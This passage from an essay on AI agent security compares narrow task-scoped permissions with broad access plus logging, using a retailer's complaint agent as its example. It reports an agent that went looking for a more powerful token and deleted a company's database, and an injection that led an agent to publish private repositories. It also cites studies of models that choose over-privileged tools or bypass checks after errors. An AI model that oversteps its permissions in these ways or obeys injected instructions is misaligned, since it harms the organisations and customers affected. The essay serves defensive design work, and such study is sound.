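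*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from programming. A user asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, a project stored on GitHub. This takes two read-only tools. The user's next request, to fix a failing build, needs permission to change code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Somebody would have to keep adjusting the agent's permissions.

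A fixed list also can't account for when an action is appropriate. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. For example, an agent that gathers details of the computer it runs on and sends them to an outside address is overreaching unless the user asked for such a report.

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, work stops, and staff who tire of the delays may grant too much access. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

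This may be why least privilege is so rare. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. A supporter of broad access could fairly say that a company that admits its access is broad and watches it closely is safer than one that relies on limits it doesn't have.

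Limits on access can even backfire. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had encountered mismatched credentials, then searched other files until it found a far more powerful token.

Agents are also easier to observe than staff. The retailer can save everything its agent read before a refund, replay the case, and correct every copy of the agent at once. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible holds here, the retailer could repair most mistakes afterwards. On this view, letting the agent work and fixing its occasional mistakes makes more sense than delaying every task to prevent them.

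### What a log leaves in place

Even with full logs, an agent with broad access still has permissions it doesn't need. The agent never needs to run a script to deal with the lamp, but because it has permission to, a misread instruction or an injection can still lead it to run one.

In the GitHub example, one common type of access token gives the agent that needed two tools about 40, of which 16 can make changes, in every repository its user can open. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading that public repository would have prevented this, while a perfect log would only have recorded which private files the agent published.

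Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders the "lethal trifecta". The retailer's agent has all three because its ordinary work is to open customer records, read customers' messages and send email. The danger comes from the combination, so a reviewer who reads the log one entry at a time may see nothing wrong with any entry. If the agent could email only the customer who complained, it would be much harder to use a prompt injection to send data to a stranger.

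The ease of observing agents is also a reason to give them narrow access. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies settled for broad job roles because nobody could change an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions before work starts. If the retailer can record each task that precisely, it has less excuse for giving every task the same access.

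Narrow access can also fail, because several narrow roles can add up to a broad one. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, warns that permissions that look harmless one at a time can combine when agents influence each other. Suppose one of the retailer's agents reads customers' messages and writes notes on orders, and another reads those notes and issues refunds. A message that misleads the first agent can then lead to a refund, even though that agent can't issue one. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can communicate directly or write something another agent reads, and reviewing what they could do together.

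### Six hundred office tasks

Noyan measured how much exposure narrower permissions remove, using 600 tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions had a weight of 3, eight had a weight of 2 and three had a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

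Noyan tested two ways to reduce this on 100 of the tasks. The first gave each task only the permissions of its department's role. The second used a classifier, a small language model trained on the other 500 tasks, to read each task and predict which permissions it needed.

| Permissions granted | Average exposure left | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 0% |
| Those of the department's role | 22.35 | 27.9% |
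| Those the classifier predicted | 4.89 | 84.2% |
| Only those in both the role and the prediction | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Few companies would give an agent every permission, so the role better represents broad access. Compared with the role, task-based limits removed another 78% of the exposure. Permissions that the task didn't need made up only 0.53 of the 4.89 that the classifier left, or about a ninth.

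But 21 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Adding the role limits raised this to 23, because two tasks needed something that their department's role didn't include. Those two mistakes account for the whole increase in the score from 84.2% to 84.4%. The score rises with every removal, right or wrong, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using the classifier in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and average precision should be at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten granted permissions were necessary. None of the six settings in the main test met both conditions. The strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lost a needed permission. Handling outside email with a fixed list of approved addresses reduced that share to 18%, still above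 the limit, with a precision of 0.940. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, only 11% of tasks lost a needed permission in one comparison, but 42% received an unnecessary one.

This gives considerable support to people who favour broad access. If the retailer handles 1,000 complaints a day and 21% lack a permission, somebody has to deal with 210 requests for more, which takes 17.5 hours at five minutes each. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. The classifier also chose permissions before the work began, so the experiment doesn't cover tasks that change partway through, such as the lamp complaint that turns into a search for a lost pallet.

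But 79% of tasks kept all the access they needed, and the other 21% don't justify giving every task broad access. The retailer could give each task in that 21% the one permission it lacked. Training the classifier also took little computing, about fourteen minutes on a single graphics processor.

The 84.4% figure refers to permissions, not incidents. A weight of 3 is a judgement about risk, not a measurement showing that a permission causes three times as much harm. All the tasks were harmless, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker could influence the task description. This is a serious concern for the retailer, because an unknown customer writes part of the description of every complaint.

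Noyan didn't test logging. Even a perfect log would leave the role's exposure at 22.35, because the measure counts permissions. The experiment therefore shows how much exposure a log would have to offset, but not whether it could.

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and making web requests in the same task. These added nothing while the classifier was working. Without it, they reduced the exposure of three departments' roles by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they would have blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of one department's. Of those 57 tasks, 56 never used both permissions in the forbidden pair. A gate that blocked one permission only after the agent had used the other should avoid nearly all of these mistakes. Noyan proposes this but hasn't tested it.

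### Access that expands and shrinks

An agent's permissions can change while it is working if the task's needs change. Microsoft recommends a minimal role for everyday work, with extra permissions that expire when the job that needed them is finished. It warns that temporary access becomes permanent without an expiry date.

Parkinson and colleagues develop this into "elastic least privilege". An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time, and it uses more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. If φ is the share of that combination the agent has already held, the amount used is multiplied by *s* = 1 / (1 − φ). For the lethal trifecta, having held one of the three elements gives *s* = 1.5, and having held two gives *s* = 3. The system refuses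 any request for the third.

An element still counts after the agent gives up the permission, because the agent may retain what it read. An ordinary lamp complaint involves a stranger's message, a customer record and an outgoing email, so a strict version of the rule would stop the agent from sending the apology. The retailer would have to split the job, perhaps by having a separate program send a standard email to the address on the order.

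Parkinson and colleagues haven't built the system, and they say how well it would work is an open question. But their proposal weakens the claim that we must either predict all the access an agent will need or grant it everything in advance.

### When agents pick the more powerful tool

Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents reliably avoided using them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools that could each complete it, three ordinary and three more powerful than the task required. In one, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or bypass them by writing directly to the employee database.

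The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Choosing a tool was excessive if the agent hadn't yet ruled out a less powerful tool that was adequate. In practice, this meant that the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It happened more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35.

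Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. After such training, one model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%.

In an October follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that the original measure misses many cases. They also counted agents that tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. In one condition, they labelled each tool with its level of power and told the agent to prefer the least powerful.

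| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Used one at any point, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Adding the instruction prevented more of it, but Parkinson and colleagues still recommend labels only as an addition to enforced limits. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates, partly because it usually tried the three ordinary tools once, reported the errors and stopped. It finished only 19.9% of tasks.

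These rates don't measure how often the retailer's agent would overreach, because the scenarios were simulations in which the ordinary tools always failed at first. In a version without these failures, two small models used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios. Results also vary between tests, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may overreach less often.

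The results are still a problem for anyone who relies on logs, because real services fail. If the retailer's refund tool times out, the agent may write the refund directly into the database. Its role allows that, so the log will show a successful, authorised action with no sign of a violation. If the agent's role doesn't allow it to write to the database, the choice of model matters much less.

### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

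An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus on ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege and the third is auditability, and each has its own practical advice. Least privilege here means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task, so a role that covers a whole job wouldn't meet it. The principles aren't law, but limits and logs are separate requirements in them, and nothing in them suggests that one can replace the other.

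In its approach to securing agents, Google also calls for both permissions that adjust to the task and the user's current intention, and logs of what the agent received, which tools it called and what they returned. Google says the logs need protection too.

NIST hasn't yet settled what it will recommend for agents. In February, it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which requests comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a demonstration. NIST staff have also begun a series of articles on the subject, including the second, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. For now, the retailer has NIST's general rules on least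 privilege and substitutes for it, with no special exception for agents.

A complete log would satisfy at most Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act has separate requirements for human oversight. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

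None of these duties binds the retailer yet. They were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them was published in July and is now in force. The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, published when negotiators agreed the dates. An agent that only handles refunds may never count as high-risk, but one that judges whether customers are creditworthy generally would.

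In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents first ran under accounts with broad access, because the company's access system couldn't tie a credential to one agent's task. A review found permissions that no role justified. No agent had misused them, but their existence was still an audit finding. In Guda and colleagues' experience, a record of what an agent did wasn't enough, and the firm also had to show that the agent couldn't have exceeded its mandate.

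The logs listed the tool calls, but auditors couldn't match them to the applicants' cases until the team added a case number to every call. This was also a legal problem, because US law requires lenders to give accurate, specific reasons when they turn somebody down.

The agents were still useful with narrower access. They settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas cases had typically taken two to three days before. The rest went to people and could take up to a week. This is the builders' own account of one deployment, and identity checks are more predictable than open-ended work. Guda and colleagues also argue that letting an agent hold tools beyond its instructions already breaches Article 26 of the AI Act. That is their interpretation, since the passage they quote requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" and doesn't mention unused permissions.

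### Does a log qualify as a substitute?

The PCI DSS conditions are a demanding but useful test of whether the retailer's log can serve as a compensating control, a substitute for a safeguard the retailer should otherwise have.

The retailer must have a **legitimate constraint** that prevents it from meeting the original requirement. It can easily limit a refund to the price of the order, so it has no such constraint for refunds. It has a better claim for an agent that investigates unfamiliar faults, because that agent's needs are hard to predict, but the claim covers only the permissions that nobody could foresee it needing.

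Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege to limit damage and to make misuse easier to investigate. A log doesn't limit damage until somebody acts on it. It can help an investigation if it records who acted and under what authority. Microsoft warns that investigations can stall even when the logs are complete, because nobody has decided whether an agent was acting as itself or for a user.

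Full logs can make broad access about as safe as narrow access only if leaks are detected and stopped quickly enough. Suppose a hijacked agent could leak *n* records in total under narrow access, or *r* records a second under broad access. Detection and reaction together must then take no longer than *n* / *r* seconds. At 20 records a second, that is a twentieth of a second if the narrow role covers one record, and 250 seconds if it covers 5,000 customers with open complaints. In the second case, a monitor that cut off the agent within a minute would hold the leak to 1,200 records, fewer than the narrow role alone would expose. Broad access can therefore match narrow access that isn't very narrow, but only with a fast automatic response.

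Logging that a firm must do anyway shouldn't count as extra protection. In the PCI council's password example, lockouts failed as a substitute partly because the standard already required them. Similarly, a lender can't replace limits on access with records it already needs to explain its decisions. NIST's exception for small organisations is consistent with this, because it accepts *more frequent* auditing. The retailer could count what it adds, such as a monitor that reads every entry or an automatic cut-off. It could also include its ordinary log in a larger package, as the council did when it combined monitoring with two measures that narrowed access. The council's examples concern passwords and software flaws, so applying them to agents is an inference.

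Broad access adds the risk that an error or an injection will lead the agent to use a permission the task never needed. A log records that use. A cap on refunds or a delay on outgoing email can reduce the harm, but then the protection comes from the cap or the delay rather than the log.

A narrow permission stays narrow until somebody changes it, but a log protects the retailer only while people and monitors keep up with it. If the agent gets a new tool, the monitor has to be able to detect misuse of that tool from the start. If a backlog of unread alerts built up, even a perfect log would no longer protect the retailer.

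By these tests, broad access with a complete log is less safe than narrow access for most of what the retailer's agent does. This conclusion is based on reasoning and on cases like PocketOS, since none of these studies tested broad access with logs against narrow access and measured the harm. The conclusion is also weaker for work where nobody can predict what access the agent will need, if the retailer can reverse any mistakes and responds quickly. An agent investigating a lost pallet may well need to read forty customers' orders at short notice, but it can do that without permission to delete them.

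## Which actions can be left to logs, and which need a check first?

The retailer can decide, for each action the agent can take, whether a log is enough or the action needs a check first.

### What a gate has to save

A rough calculation can show when a check before an action is worthwhile. The formula below is an illustration with invented figures, not an established method.

A gate saves money when it stops a harmful action that a later review wouldn't have fully reversed. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *g* the share of harmful actions that the gate catches. Without the gate, a review would find the harm in time with probability *d*, and the retailer would then undo a share *u* of the loss. The gate's average saving per action is *q* × *L* × *g* × (1 − *d* × *u*).

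The gate also blocks a share *f* of harmless actions, at a cost of *b* each time, and every check costs *k*. So the gate pays if:

*q* × *L* × *g* × (1 − *d* × *u*) > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *b* + *k*

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the gate catches 90% of those but also wrongly blocks 1.2% of harmless actions, as Aegis did in its test. If each false block costs $2 of somebody's time and the check itself is free, the gate costs about 2.4 cents an action.

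| | File edit under version control | Outgoing payment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if harmful (*L*) | $200 | $20,000 |
| Chance that review finds it in time (*d*) | 90% | Makes no difference |
| Share of the loss then undone (*u*) | 95% | 0% |
| Gate's saving per action | 0.3 cents | $1.80 |
| Gate's cost per action | 2.4 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Loss at which the gate breaks even | About $1,840 | About $267 |

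Checking file edits before they run costs about nine times what it saves. For payments, the savings are 75 times the cost of the check. Most of that difference arises because the loss from a bad payment is a hundred times larger. Being able to undo the edit accounts for a factor of about seven.

By these figures, a general-purpose gate would barely be worth using to prevent a $360 overpayment for a lamp, and wouldn't be worth using to prevent a wrong refund of $40. But a rule that compares the refund with the price of the order should block very few legitimate refunds. If its false-block rate were 0.01%, it would be worth using against losses above about $2. A precise rule can therefore be worth applying where a mistake would lose too little money to justify a general-purpose gate.

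Human approval is much more expensive. If a manager earns $30 an hour and takes five minutes, each check costs $2.50, and checking every payment is worthwhile only if a harmful one would lose more than about $28,000. If a rule instead sends the manager only unusual refunds, of which one in 100 is wrong, the break-even loss falls to about $280, provided the manager catches 90% of the bad ones. If the manager caught only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, it would rise to about $1,860.

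*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. It assigns a cost to each decision the agent makes alone, a higher cost to each decision the agent passes to a person, and a penalty to each mistake the agent makes alone. Passing a decision to a person is worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds the difference between the two costs.

### What the calculation leaves out

The retailer doesn't know *q*. If one file edit in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the gate on edits would break even at about $184 and might then be worth having. *q* can also change overnight, because an outsider who finds a prompt injection that works will send it again. A harmless first month is therefore weak evidence about *q* after such a discovery.

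Averages also don't show whether a single loss could close the business. Suppose a script has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible $2 million loss. Under the formula, a gate on that script is worth $1.80 a run, the same as the gate on payments. But the retailer could absorb a $20,000 loss and might not survive the larger one, so it should gate the script even if the average saving looks small.

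The formula treats each action separately, whereas copies of an agent tend to repeat the same fault. A thousand bad edits at once are harder to undo than a thousand spread over a year, so *u* falls when the retailer most needs it to be high. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a related effect, in which errors build on earlier actions that nobody reviewed. Its expected cost per action is:

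*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly errors spread. The lowest-cost policy is to review either everything or nothing if errors don't spread, but it can be a mixture if they do. In the worked examples, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when the harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and 8% when it is four fifths. Once the harm exceeds the cost of a review, the best policy is to review everything. The model is conceptual, and the percentages depend on the chosen value of *β*.

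Some actions also harm people whose losses don't appear in the retailer's accounts. If the agent emails a customer's new address to a violent ex-partner, the retailer might pay a modest settlement while the customer has to move house. The retailer shouldn't use the size of the settlement to decide whether an email like that needs a check before it is sent.

### Sorting the retailer's actions

The calculation is most useful for ordinary actions with limited losses. For the rest, the retailer has to decide which outcomes it won't accept at any price. One reasonable way to sort its agent's actions is:

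| Action | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the returns policy or stock levels | Log only | They contain no personal data, and reading them changes nothing |
| Draft a reply or add a note to a complaint | Log only | No customer sees the draft, and the software keeps earlier versions |
| Open the record of a customer with an open complaint | Log with a rate cap | Nobody can undo a disclosure, but a cap limits how many records one mistake exposes |
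| Change the status of a complaint | Log with a rate cap | The log holds the old status, so repair is easy unless thousands change |
| Refund $100 or less | Automatic gate | The money may not come back, and a rule can check the price and any earlier refund |
| Email a customer | Automatic gate | Nobody can recall the email, but software can check the recipient and whose data it contains |
| Change a delivery address | Automatic gate | A stranger could redirect a parcel, so the customer should confirm through contact details already on file |
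| Refund more than $100 | Human approval | These refunds are few and costly enough to justify a manager's time |
| Run a script that changes the live database | Human approval | One call can do enormous damage, and an engineer can first read the results of a test on a copy |
| Delete the database or its backups | No permission | No complaint requires it |
| Change the logs, the gates or its own permissions | No permission | The agent could disable the other safeguards |

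The levels depend on each other. The agent can open customer records without a gate partly because its emails have one. If the retailer later gave the agent a web browser, the agent would have another way to send data out, and the retailer would have to reconsider whether opening records needs a gate.

The email gate has to check the message's contents as well as its recipient, because the person complaining may have planted the injection. An email to the address on the order would then go to the attacker, so the gate should block any message that contains another customer's details.

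The retailer also needs a rule for actions that aren't on the list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. The system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends whatever remains to a person. A new tool's actions therefore need human approval until somebody classifies the tool. According to the paper, broad categories will block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

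An action can also fit its category and still fall outside the agent's job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter a new contract. A rule about amounts would let the payment through, so the gate also has to check whether the payment is part of the agent's task.

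For large refunds, tianpan.co suggests splitting the tool in two. The first half works out the amount, checks eligibility and saves the proposed refund. The second half pays it, but only with a token released once a manager has approved the exact amount and the card it goes to. The agent can't change the amount after that.

The agent shouldn't assign these levels itself. The blog also advises against letting the tool's builder assign them, because builders tend to call their tools reversible to avoid delays. It suggests at least two reviewers, one of them from another team.

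### How published schemes compare

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to do any two of three things without supervision within a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with outsiders. If the agent needs to do all three, it must have human approval or another reliable check. A session is a stretch of work in which the agent keeps the same context.

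Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but broadened the third element to cover making changes as well as communicating. The lamp complaint would therefore count even if the agent only issued a refund and never sent an email. For such cases, Meta prefers human approval and conventional software checks, and describes supervision by other agents as a subject for further research. The retailer's price rule fits that advice better than a model that reads apology emails.

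Looking at the whole session helps catch dangerous combinations that a list of single actions can miss. But Meta designed the rule to protect against prompt injection, so a coding agent that reads only trusted material could satisfy it and still delete a production database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

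Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) starts from the action instead. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything a user has chosen to control. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and messages. Read literally, that would require a manager to approve every $40 refund and every apology message, although IMDA also warns that people who approve too much stop paying attention. With its list, the retailer accepts more risk on small refunds to keep the manager's attention for large ones.

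IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- An agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
- For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it.
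- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

This is close to the retailer's list, but the first group looks too broad. Dayos reasons that its audits can correct any error there because every action is reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password back but can't undo the disclosure of whatever the impostor read in the meantime, which could be as long as two weeks.

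Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend stricter controls in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having several agents agree before a moderate-stakes action goes ahead. High-stakes actions should also need a person's approval. But agents that run on the same model may all approve the same mistake.

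The agencies also say that organisations should never give agents broad access and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that followed this closely might not let an agent handle refunds and customers' addresses at all. The agencies are slightly more permissive than the retailer's list about deleting logs, since they would let an agent do it once a person approved. That may suit an agent that manages storage, but an agent that answers complaints has no reason to delete logs.

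OpenAI's guide recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The retailer's list is looser because it lets the agent change a complaint's status without a check. The guide also offers a useful test, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before it needs somebody else's decision. For the retailer's agent, that might be issuing small refunds up to the hourly limit. If the agent could delete the shop's data without anyone else's approval, no amount of logging would justify that access.

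All these schemes put stronger safeguards on actions that could do serious damage, and most give particular weight to whether anyone can undo them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion. It also considers how much time a reviewer has, whether something independent of the agent can verify the action, and whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads. The last two help explain why small refunds don't need a manager's approval. Strangers write the complaints the agent reads, but the retailer can check the amount against the order.

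*CASEL* (2026) scores each tool call as the agent makes it, rather than relying on fixed categories. The score is the estimated chance that the call is wrong multiplied by the estimated consequence. Based on that score and the overhead of each option, the system runs the call, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox, asks for clarification, seeks approval or declines. A $90 refund could then get more scrutiny on a confusing order than on a simple one. A poor estimate can let a dangerous call through with too little checking, so the retailer would still want some fixed limits.

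Meta and the cybersecurity agencies don't report measurements showing that their rules reduce harm, and the account of Dayos describes one company's practice without a comparison group. Their agreement is a reason to take reversibility and impact seriously, but it doesn't establish exact cutoffs, such as a $100 limit on refunds made without a check.

### When to move an action to another level

A retailer that starts cautiously will want to remove some checks later. The cybersecurity agencies recommend widening an agent's access in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or revoke it. It is hard to know how much good behaviour is enough to justify wider access.

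*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the common practice of dropping a check after ten approvals without a problem. After *n* correct actions in a row, the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten approvals this is 25.9%, so the agent could still be wrong about a quarter of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 approvals in a row without a problem, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

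At 4,000 refunds a day, the agent would produce 30,000 in just over a week. But reviewing them at a minute each would take 500 hours, and the record is evidence only if the reviewers would have noticed a bad refund. The retailer could test this by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue, with no real money attached, and counting how many the reviewers reject. The test would also let it estimate *g* for a gate, or *d* for an after-the-fact audit.

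The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A new model, a new tool or rewritten instructions break that assumption, so the count should start again. A clean record with honest customers is also weak evidence of how the agent will respond to a prompt injection, so the retailer has to test that separately.

Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, a company that makes a gate of this kind. Their system keeps a separate record for each type of action on each resource, so a thousand good refunds don't count towards an exemption for running scripts. Of its 33 types of action, the 13 most severe can never become exempt. The retailer could likewise require a check every time a script would change the live database, because a single failure could cost more than the retailer would save by skipping years of approvals.

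Moving an action to a stricter level should take much less evidence. One serious incident is enough if the next could be irreversible. The retailer can also watch for earlier signs, such as staff reversing more of the agent's actions, which tianpan.co recommends tracking. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond. If a manager approves every large refund within two seconds, the retailer effectively has no human approval. It should then send the manager fewer cases or apply a stronger automatic rule before cases reach the manager.

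Sometimes the log shows that an agent never uses a permission, which is a reason to remove it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends looking for unused permissions more often in agents that can do more damage, and having a person check whether upcoming work still needs those permissions. An agent that hasn't used its access to the stock records since spring may need it for the annual count in January. The retailer can remove that access now and grant it again for the week of the count.
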